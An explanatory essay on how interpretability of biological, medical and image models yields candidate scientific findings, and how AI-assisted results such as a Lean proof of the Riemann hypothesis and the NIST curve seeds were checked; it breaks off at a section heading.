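Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for individual concepts in these models, and software can do much of the naming. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, turning the 320 numbers in each of its six layers into 10,240 features. They then checked whether each feature was active where Swiss-Prot, a database of expert protein descriptions, labels a known concept such as a binding site.

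They scored each match by combining precision, P, with recall, R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision is the share of a feature's active residues that carry the label. Recall is normally the share of labelled residues where the feature is active, but this definition penalises features that mark a small part of a large region. One feature was active at just two positions in each of the 45 tyrosine recombinases (enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA) in the test. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011 and its F1 was 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a labelled region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the F1 to 1. This adjustment is sensible, but it also makes matches easier to get.

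At a threshold of 0.5, up to 2,548 features in a layer, about a quarter of the total, matched a known concept, and they covered 143 of the 433 concepts tested. Individual neurons gave at most 46 matches. When the team shuffled the model's weights, no features matched the more complex concepts, so the matches depend on what the model has learned. Across all layers, fewer than 20 per cent of the features matched Swiss-Prot annotations.

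Some of the features' apparent mistakes turned out to be labels missing from the database. One feature was active in a protein that Swiss-Prot did not list as having a Nudix motif, a short pattern found in a group of enzymes. Another database, InterPro, already recorded the motif. InterPro also confirmed a missing label for a protein-cutting enzyme. The features can therefore find gaps in a database, but neither fact was new. Simon and Zou's suggested locations for binding sites in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars were more original but still needed validation.

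Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a similar tool, InterProt, and had people rate how interpretable its features were. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, they report that ESM-2 represents a protein using both general features and features specific to one protein family. Family-specific features may be easy to recognise because biologists have already named the families.

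The same approach works on DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the company and the Arc Institute trained autoencoders on one of the model's layers and compared the features with known biological concepts on a large scale. One feature seemed to detect prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome.

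An independent benchmark, *LAMBDA*, then tested that feature as a prophage detector. It worked well in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while a classifier built on Evo 2 reached 0.680. The autoencoder had found a useful signal without prophage labels, but people could name the signal only because they knew what prophages look like, and the first name they gave it overstated its reliability.

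Laboratory data also support some of the named features. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features with experiments in which biologists had mutated proteins and measured how well they still worked. The more positions at which a single mutation silenced a named feature, the more function the protein lost. The autoencoders had not learned from those experiments. This is better evidence than a match with a label because it links the feature to what the protein does. However, these were all features that the researchers had aligned with known parts of proteins.

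### When every feature has a name

Naming the remaining features now takes little human time. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features from examples, then used the descriptions to predict how active each feature would be in other proteins. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for a newer protein model. The agents assigned 2,984 features to binding sites, 3,096 to structural motifs and 1,189 to catalysis, the speeding up of chemical reactions.

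But an accurate description of a feature may contain nothing new. A language model writes it using biologists' existing vocabulary and annotations, so it may describe an unfamiliar pattern as a slightly odd example of a familiar one. The features that match known biology are therefore the easiest to identify, but they teach biologists the least. A feature that fits no existing label could reflect unknown biology, a quirk of the database or an artefact of the autoencoder, and a better description won't show which.

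Known patterns are also a small sample of what might exist. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 hand-curated entries as of 2025. To establish a motif experimentally, researchers have to locate protein regions that share a function and then align them to find the pattern. Autoencoders could supply many candidates, but researchers would still have to do most of that work.

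### Opening the structure predictors themselves

In 2026 several teams traced step by step how the structure predictors calculate a shape. These programs keep one set of activations for each residue and another for each pair of residues, and update both through 48 blocks. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold. They ran each program on a protein containing a helix and replaced some of the program's activations with those from a hairpin, which is two side-by-side strands joined by a tight turn.

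Replacing both the residue and the pair activations in every block produced a hairpin in about 40 per cent of some 10,000 attempts. The team then used the successful cases to find out when each set mattered. Replacing the residue activations worked only in the first few blocks, while replacing the pair activations worked from about block 25 onwards. The early blocks seem to pass chemical information about the residues to the pairs, and the later blocks seem to turn it into distances.

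Electric charge was part of that information. The team found a direction in the activations that separates positive from negative residues, then used it to make one helix look more positive and its neighbour more negative. All three programs began to predict hairpins, as if the opposite charges had pulled the chain together. When the team gave both strands of a real hairpin the same charge, ESMFold moved them about 10 ångströms apart.

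This is good causal evidence that the programs use charge, and it makes it less plausible that they only recognise whole folds. It doesn't settle the dispute over physics, because opposite charges also occur together in the evolutionary record, and a network could learn the pattern from that record. Lu and colleagues remark that a structural biologist would recognise the mechanism, so biologists didn't need the network in order to learn it.

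Khire and colleagues trained probes at each block of OpenFold to predict how far apart every pair of residues would be in the final structure, using 552 proteins. The probes explained half of the variation in these distances at the start, 83 per cent by block 18 and 93 per cent at the end. By block 9, the predicted distances were accurate enough to reconstruct the right overall fold in a typical case.

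The team also checked whether the distances were geometrically possible. For example, if two sides of a triangle measure 5 and 6 ångströms, the third can't measure 13. Such violations fell in two stages, with a rise in between. Khire and colleagues suggest that the network alternates between using evolutionary information and correcting the geometry. They caution that the pattern may partly reflect how accurate the probes were, because a similar rise and fall appeared when they shuffled the probes' errors at random.

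Liu and colleagues went furthest in naming the parts of the calculation. They trained autoencoders at five of ESMFold's blocks, had a language model label 8,567 features, and traced which features influence one another. Known biochemistry supported about 73 per cent of the links. For example, a feature for leucine influenced one for contacts between distant parts of the chain, which makes sense because leucine tends to sit in the interior of a protein, where distant parts meet. The researchers rejected a link from a feature for helices to one for valine because valine fits poorly in a helix.

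This scoring can catch nonsensical links but can't identify discoveries, because it counts every rejected link as a failure. A link might be rejected because of a wrong label, a flaw in ESMFold, or chemistry that nobody has worked out yet. Liu and colleagues also switched off features, and the effect on downstream features was 1.42 times that of a comparable control. This is evidence that the links describe ESMFold, whether or not they hold in real proteins.

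No laboratory appears to have confirmed a new folding mechanism first found inside a protein model. The closest candidates are much narrower. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined a model that predicts how much heat nanobodies, small antibody fragments, can withstand. Some of its features matched known causes of stability, such as the sulphur bonds that hold parts of a protein together. Others pointed to residues that nobody had linked to stability. Experts still had to do much of the work of interpreting the features by hand. A laboratory could test each of these residues by changing it and measuring the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds, which takes far less work than testing a general theory of folding.

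## Teaching people to see what a diagnostic or image model sees

A neural network can usually tell from a photograph of a retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, whether it belongs to a man or a woman, which ophthalmologists can't do. Researchers can check predictions of a patient's sex or survival against the records, whereas biologists who find an unfamiliar feature in a protein model may not know whether it means anything. If a network predicts better than experts and known risk factors on new cases, the images contain a signal that people have missed.

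To identify the signal, researchers collect or create images that isolate it, ask people to describe what they see, and test whether others can use the description to make predictions. This doesn't always work. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) cites work by Pierson and colleagues in which a network predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays better than clinicians did, but nobody could isolate the knee defects it had detected.

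People can also settle on a plausible but wrong description of what the network uses. Suppose every dog in a set of photographs is outdoors and every cat is indoors. A network could learn to tell grass from carpet, while someone studying its answers concludes that it uses the ears. That description would seem to work on these photographs but fail on a photograph of a dog indoors.

### Naming what a network saw in mugshots

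Ludwig and Mullainathan studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. They trained a network to predict the judge's decision, not whether the defendant is dangerous, from the defendant's mugshot alone. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a random jailed defendant a higher score than a random released one, was 0.625. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

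That is less weak than it sounds, because judges' decisions are hard to predict from anything. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted risk 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. Jailing rates for violent and non-violent charges differed by only 4.8 points.

Age, sex, race, skin colour and impressions that psychologists had already studied, such as trustworthiness, explained only 22.3 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, so most of the signal was unfamiliar. People shown pairs of real mugshots correctly guessed which defendant the judge had jailed 51.4 per cent of the time.

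The team altered one face at a time, because any two real faces differ in too many ways for a comparison to reveal much. Heat maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, didn't help either. One made for a network that estimates age highlighted almost the whole face. To alter a face, the team used a second network, G, which had learned to turn a list of numbers, z, into a realistic mugshot. They changed z in small steps along the gradient of m(G(z)), where m is the predicted chance of jail. The gradient is the direction that raises the prediction fastest. Changing the pixels directly would also have raised it, but the result would have stopped looking like a face. In one example, the predicted chance of jail ranged from 13 to 41 per cent across the altered versions.

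The team showed 54 people 50 of these pairs each, asked which face the network rated more likely to go to jail, and told them the answer after each pair. Their accuracy began near chance and reached 67 per cent after 30 pairs. When the team asked how the faces differed, nearly 40 per cent mentioned how well groomed the person looked. The team then trained a new network on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming, made new pairs, and showed them to 52 other people. About 22 per cent of the comments described a heavier or fuller face. Judges released the best-groomed quarter of defendants at a rate 5.5 percentage points higher than the least-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter at a rate 7 points higher than the least heavy-faced quarter.

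Ludwig and Mullainathan worried that people might read their own ideas into the altered faces, as they do with the inkblots in a Rorschach test. They therefore had three assistants who did not know the findings group the comments, rather than naming the features themselves. A separate group of 343 people rated real mugshots for grooming on a nine-point scale. These ratings tracked the network's predictions, which would not be expected if people had only imagined the feature. When grooming was one standard deviation higher, the predicted chance of jail was 1.74 percentage points lower. The team checked how heavy the faces looked in the same way and found a drop of 2.17 points.

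This rules out pure invention, but the network may still respond to something narrower, such as beards, which people count as part of grooming. The ratings also don't show that grooming influences judges. In another experiment, volunteers acted as judges and saw criminal records alongside faces that the team had altered at random. They chose to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants more often, which is some evidence of a causal effect, though not in a real court.

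Fifteen staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society did not seem to know about either feature. They rarely mentioned grooming and almost never mentioned heavy faces. Their forecasts for 360 mugshots were still about as good as the network's. Combining the staff's and the network's forecasts explained roughly twice as much as either alone, so the staff were probably using different cues from the network.

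Naming the features cost little. In the task with real mugshots, participants earned $3 plus 5 cents for each correct answer, up to $5.50. At that rate, the 106 people who studied altered faces would have cost less than $600. Checking the first feature named, grooming, took far more work and used 192,280 ratings. Neither figure includes the researchers' own time.

### Telling men's retinas from women's

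In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that inferred sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated this. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians later came close with a network they trained on 84,743 photographs without writing any code. It had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5 per cent, which fell to 78.6 per cent on 252 photographs from a specialist eye centre.

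Heat maps from the 2018 network mostly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they didn't show what differed there between the sexes. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used such pictures only as a source of ideas. They trained their own network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, leaving out diseased ones in case some diseases are more common in one sex. They then studied visualisations of how the network reached its answers and wrote down 14 differences they could measure.

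They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and found nine significant differences. They then retested the nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five were still significant. In men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and nodes, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was darker. Three of the five differences describe the size of the same network of vessels, so they are probably not independent discoveries.

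The second set of photographs matters because some tests give significant results by chance. An earlier study by Yamashita and colleagues compared about 40 measurements in a single set of photographs. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about two of the 40 would look significant even if men's and women's eyes were identical. Delavari and colleagues criticise the study for not correcting for this.

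They then trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the new features. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, or than 31 non-experts. After a brief session, their scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. Non-experts improved too, according to the Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*, so learning the features doesn't seem to require years of looking at eyes. The ophthalmologists' accuracy may still have been modest after training. If one standard deviation were 5 percentage points, for example, that gain would take an ophthalmologist from 50 to about 63 per cent.

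The two rounds of testing guard well against naming a difference that doesn't exist, but much less well against naming one that the network doesn't use, because they compare men with women without running the network again. There is some reason to think that networks also use other information. The one that clinicians trained was right for 85.4 per cent of healthy eyes from the eye centre but only 69.4 per cent of those with disease in the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp central vision, and none of the five features specifically describes the fovea. Darkening the area around the optic disc in a photograph and running the network again would test more directly whether it uses that feature.

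In March 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive. Knowing a patient's sex from a retina has little clinical use, and Delavari and colleagues chose the task because the labels are plentiful. They have since moved to a medical question, whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), they matched the men and women for age, ethnicity and disease severity so that a network could not rely on those differences.

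### Tumour cells next to fat

Doctors treating colon cancer need to know which patients are likely to die of it, because chemotherapy helps some patients and only harms others. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a system on microscope slides and survival records from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria, without telling it which parts of a tumour mattered.

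They tested the system on two further groups, of 1,239 and 738 patients. All had cancer that was either stage II or, if it had reached the lymph nodes, stage III. Among stage II patients in the first group, 73 per cent of those with high-risk scores survived the cancer for five years, compared with 89 per cent of those with low-risk scores. In the second group the figures were 57 and 86 per cent. Age, sex, tumour grade and the other standard clinical measures explained only 18 per cent of the variation in the system's scores.

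To find out what explained the rest, the team used a separate network that judges how similar two images look to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups. They measured how much of each patient's tumour belonged to each group, then used these amounts to predict the risk scores. The 200 groups together explained 73 to 80 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the best ten explained 57 to 61 per cent.

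The system rated one group as far more dangerous than any other, with an average score of 2.76 compared with 0.97 for the next. Pathologists who examined its patches saw small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which the team called the tumour-adipose feature. Two pathologists and three other people then looked at 200 patches and decided which ones contained it. They were right between 87 and 95.5 per cent of the time, so the description and examples were good enough for people to find the same patches as the computer.

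Wulczyn and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tumours of one depth category, and the feature still predicted survival. This matters because much of the fat lies beyond the muscular wall of the bowel, so the feature might only have shown how deep the tumour had grown, which pathologists already record. The feature's name may still be too simple. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, which used similar groups and also found one containing fat, warns that a group can mix several visual features, so there may be no exact definition that fits every patch.

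Pathologists then tried to use the feature without the system. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) describes how two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years' experience in this field, studied example images and discussed some practice cases. Between December 2021 and February 2022, they examined slides from 258 patients in Monza, Italy, through an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. Each recorded the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

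They agreed on the exact category in 72 per cent of cases, and on whether the feature was widespread in 90 per cent. Two people can often agree by chance when most cases are negative, so the study also reports Cohen's kappa, which was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pathologists routinely judge whether a tumour has invaded small vessels on the same kind of slide, and L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for that task.

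Within six years, 40 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died, compared with 71 of the other 195. After allowing for stage, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). The feature made no clear difference when it appeared in one place (a ratio of 0.91) or several (1.00). These figures look more like a threshold than a steady rise, although L'Imperio and colleagues say that risk depends on the amount. Their main planned comparison, which counted patients with the feature in several places as positive, gave a ratio of 1.55 for death from any cause. The ratio for death from the cancer itself was 1.86, but this was not statistically significant because only 36 patients had died of it.

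This is the strongest case here of doctors reconstructing what a medical model found. They could describe the feature, recognise it and make useful predictions without the model. The study gives dates but not the hours spent, so we can safely conclude only that learning was quick enough for two specialists to train themselves and score 258 patients within a few months.

People could probably have made this finding without the model, however. Pathologists had independently noticed direct contact between tumour cells and fat, as Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, reports substantial overlap between the pathologists' feature and the model's. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores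 in colorectal cancer*, a study of more than 4,000 patients, also found this contact more often in tumours that deep learning had rated as high risk. The agreement makes it more likely that the feature is real. But every study in the meta-analysis looked back at old cases, so the meta-analysis can't show whether patients do better when doctors act on the feature.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

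Blood contains short pieces of DNA from dead cells. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, and trained it on human DNA and methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The company then used the model's activations to train a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from the DNA fragments in blood. The classifier's training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

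In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reported that the classifier relied mainly on fragment length. The team had expected it to use methylation, which earlier research had linked to the disease. Probes could detect both in the activations, so to find out which the classifier used, the team trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each of its features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

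The team then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone. They calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of DNA. They kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data. On 25 people from a separate study, this classifier had an AUC of 0.78. One that used only methylation scored 0.55, and one that combined length, methylation and the types of cell the DNA came from scored 0.84.

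These numbers are very uncertain because they come from only 25 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so methylation could be just as good. Goodfire describes the work as an early proof of concept and says tests on larger groups are under way.

Unlike the retinal team, Goodfire and Prima Mente measured whether the network's answer depended on the signal they had named. It is much less clear that the signal comes from the disease, and Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could instead reflect how the data were collected. To reduce this risk, the team ranked the measurements within each person instead of comparing raw lengths, and tested the result on people from a different study. The final classifier also failed to detect Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.51, so it is probably not picking up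 a general sign of brain disease. These checks don't explain why Alzheimer's would change the length of DNA fragments.

### How much accuracy survives

A named feature can be real and still leave out most of what the network knows. The simplest way to measure the loss is to compare how far each one improves on guessing:

share kept = (feature − guessing) / (network − guessing)

Each term is an AUC or an accuracy. Economists use a similar measure, called completeness, to compare their theories with machine learning. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) mentions that a leading model of how people learn in repeated games was only about 30 per cent complete.

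| Case | Network | Readable features | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer, first test group | AUC 0.698 | AUC 0.661 | 81% |
| Colon cancer, second test group | AUC 0.686 | AUC 0.682 | 98% |
| Judges' decisions | AUC 0.625 | AUC 0.553 | 42% |
| Sex from retinas | 86.5% accuracy | 77.9% accuracy | 76%, from different photographs |
| Alzheimer's disease | Comparable to leading protein markers | AUC 0.78 | Unknown |

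The colon cancer figures are the most encouraging, because one visible feature did almost as well as the full system. But a computer measured the amount of that feature. The two pathologists' results are death rates in a different group of patients, which can't be converted into a share of the system's accuracy. The difference between 81 and 98 per cent may also be due to chance. Among stage III patients in the second group, the single feature did better than the system, with an AUC of 0.682 against 0.655.

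The retinal figure is only a rough guide. It compares measurements by Yamashita and colleagues, which came from clinical knowledge and not from a network, with the network that clinicians trained. The share rises from 76 to 98 per cent if the benchmark is instead the network's accuracy at the eye centre. The ophthalmologists' gain of 2.63 standard deviations can't provide a better estimate, because it compares them with their own earlier scores and not with the network.

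The choice of scale can change the result even within one study. Grooming and heavy faces captured 42 per cent of the mugshot network's advantage in AUC, but only 18 per cent of the variance in judges' decisions that the network explained (0.0061 out of 0.0331). For weak predictors like these, the advantage in AUC is roughly proportional to the correlation, while the variance explained is proportional to its square, and 0.42 squared is about 0.18. Shares from different studies are therefore comparable only on the same scale.

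Even a high share doesn't show that the network uses the feature, because two different signals can predict the same outcome equally well. For example, people's ratings of how heavy a face looked still helped predict judges' decisions after Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for the network's own prediction, so the ratings captured something that the network had missed or measured poorly.

Some of the loss in the mugshot study also comes from the raters. Two people's grooming scores for the same face correlated at only 0.14, and averaging about 11 scores per face removes only part of that noise. But better ratings would probably not eliminate the loss. Grooming, heavy faces and every previously known feature together explained just 27 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions. The rest may be many weak cues, each needing another round of altering faces, naming the cue and rating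 it. Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped after two rounds and left open how many more were possible.

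## Checking that a model's finding is true

The teams that studied retinas, tumours and mugshots could test their ideas against existing records. Many findings have no such records, so someone has to produce the evidence, which can take from less than a second to years. A laptop can regenerate a disputed cryptographic constant in well under a second, and a server could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in minutes. If a drug for scarred lungs that AI helped to design works, it will have needed about nine years of tests before doctors can prescribe it.

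### Four questions about a proof in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had worked out with the company's model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a written proof.

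Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes the blog Xena, had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging Lean code written by AI. His four questions are whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement the Lean and Mathlib communities issued the day after the release, answers all four.

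A formal statement can be wrong even though Lean accepts it as meaningful. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous. If someone had accidentally defined a zeta function with no zeros, the Riemann hypothesis would hold trivially, and the code could still pass every other test.

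Alpöge used the definition that was already in Mathlib:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every n = 0, 1, 2, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

The expression −2(n + 1) covers the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no finite value at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the definition leaves that point out. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that the formal statement came from. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement before Alpöge's proof existed, so this part of the checking was already done.

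Other theorems need far more of this work. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

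When Lean compiles a proof, it checks every file and rejects any step that does not follow. The code for the Riemann hypothesis compiled without errors, and dozens of people repeated the process and got the same exported proof, though they needed powerful computers to do it. When Buzzard tried to compile Claude's earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because code written by AI could in theory delete his files.

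A Lean proof that compiles may prove something other than what its title suggests. An author could change a definition or assume the theorem as an axiom. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing the theorem's statement, which imported only Mathlib and left the proof blank. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. The proof also used only Lean's three standard axioms.

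The remaining danger was a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks whether each step is valid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes such a bug from four months earlier. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because the kernel skipped a check. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug.

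For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers ran several checkers written by different programmers in different languages. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) says that a bug in the compiler used to build con-leche could still cause an error. Lean's developers guard against this by translating con-leche into another programming language, which is very unlikely to have the same bug. After these checks, the chance that the theorem is false is negligible.

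### Minutes of computing, after years of preparation

The proof has 175,187 modules, or separate files of code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks and published the timings in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checker nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to check the exported proof on 80 threads (streams of work that a processor handles at the same time), and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

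Multiplying the minutes by the threads gives about 37 thread-hours for nanoda and 3.5 for con-leche. At 5 cents per thread-hour, a fairly typical price for rented computing, the nanoda run would cost about $2 and the con-leche run about 20 cents. Memory is a bigger obstacle for someone with an ordinary computer. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes, and the full comparison with Lean's own tool needs about 100. But nobody has to compile the 17 million lines again, because Sutherland published the exported proof as a 7.7-gigabyte download.

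How long a check takes depends heavily on the checker's design. Lean's official kernel had accepted every module separately by the evening of the release. But it can use only one thread to check the whole export, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that this check was still running on the morning of 22 November.

These low prices depend on work that people did earlier. Mathlib's contributors had spent years writing and reviewing definitions. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes starting on the ideas behind con-leche on 30 July, after AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Claude wrote the checker and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean included it by mid-October. Nobody has published the total hours behind either effort, but the next proof can use the same library and checkers.

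Checking a long proof by reading it takes much more of an expert's time. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a general form of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already been reading the draft for months (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

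### Why a checked proof may explain nothing

A proof checker verifies one step at a time. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier lines, A and "A implies B". A computer can confirm this for every line without distinguishing the lines that contain the main idea from the routine ones, so a proof would still pass if someone added a thousand valid but irrelevant steps.

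Alpöge's code has about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. He drafted a written version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. Maier observes that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument at the time, and mathematicians have since begun trying to work it out. They can already use the theorem safely in other proofs, but they have not reconstructed it by the standard used here because they cannot yet say why it is true.

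A Lean proof also does not guarantee that an accompanying written proof is right. When AI translates an argument into Lean, it can fill a gap with a different argument that works, leaving the gap in the written version. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's written proof of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not match the Lean proof published with it. Someone who studied the written proof to understand the theorem could be studying an argument that nobody had checked.

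Software can reduce this problem by following a paper's own proof instead of finding a new one. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that translate each numbered result of a statistics paper, along with its proof, into Lean. Separate agents write and review the translations. The system labels each result as verified, verified under stated assumptions, faulty at a particular step, or unfinished. Wang tested it on the original versions of three published papers that were later corrected. In all three, it found the known error at the step named in the correction, as well as other problems that people then confirmed by hand. Three papers are too few to show how often it would miss an error, but they show that written proofs can also become easier to check.

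### Regenerating numbers from 1997

Some findings need no proof because anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the answers. For example, you can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about maps made of polynomials, by multiplying the polynomials out. You can check a finding about the origin of the seeds behind a widely used American digital signature standard in the same way, by repeating the calculation.

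The standard uses elliptic curves, equations of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b in which the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number. To obtain b, the standard's designers put a number called a seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can pick a seed to produce a chosen output. But a dishonest designer could try a huge number of seeds and keep one that gave a weak curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation. Jerry Solinas, who had worked on them at the agency, remembered hashing a joke about giving "Bob and Jerry" a raise, and people had searched for the phrase without success.

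Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude, without mentioning the joke, and had an answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that the designers had started from the computer's clock.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, wrote a separate program to test this. The program, described in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), sets the generator to a time in seconds, draws bytes one at a time, and treats every 20 bytes as a candidate seed. It then rejects candidates that don't give a valid curve. Starting from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of P-256, one of the most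 widely used curves. Reaching it takes 36,840 bytes, which a laptop can produce almost instantly. Testing all the candidate curves as well takes minutes. Valsorda published his confirmation within two days of Anthropic's claim.

The match could hardly be a coincidence. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, and every published seed appears within roughly the first 6,000 to 7,000 candidates in its run, which multiplies the number of possibilities by roughly 2¹³. The procedure could therefore have produced about 2³⁹ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. A seed from some other source would have about a 1 in 2¹²¹ chance of being among them, and the procedure reproduces the seeds of all five main curves.

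The result also makes deliberate sabotage much less plausible. According to Valsorda, the most detailed scheme anyone had proposed would have needed 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from. Someone free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, would have had about 2³⁰. Rerunning the program shows where the numbers came from, but nobody knows why the designers published only ten of the 21 valid seeds on Valsorda's list.

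### From 39,312 compounds to two

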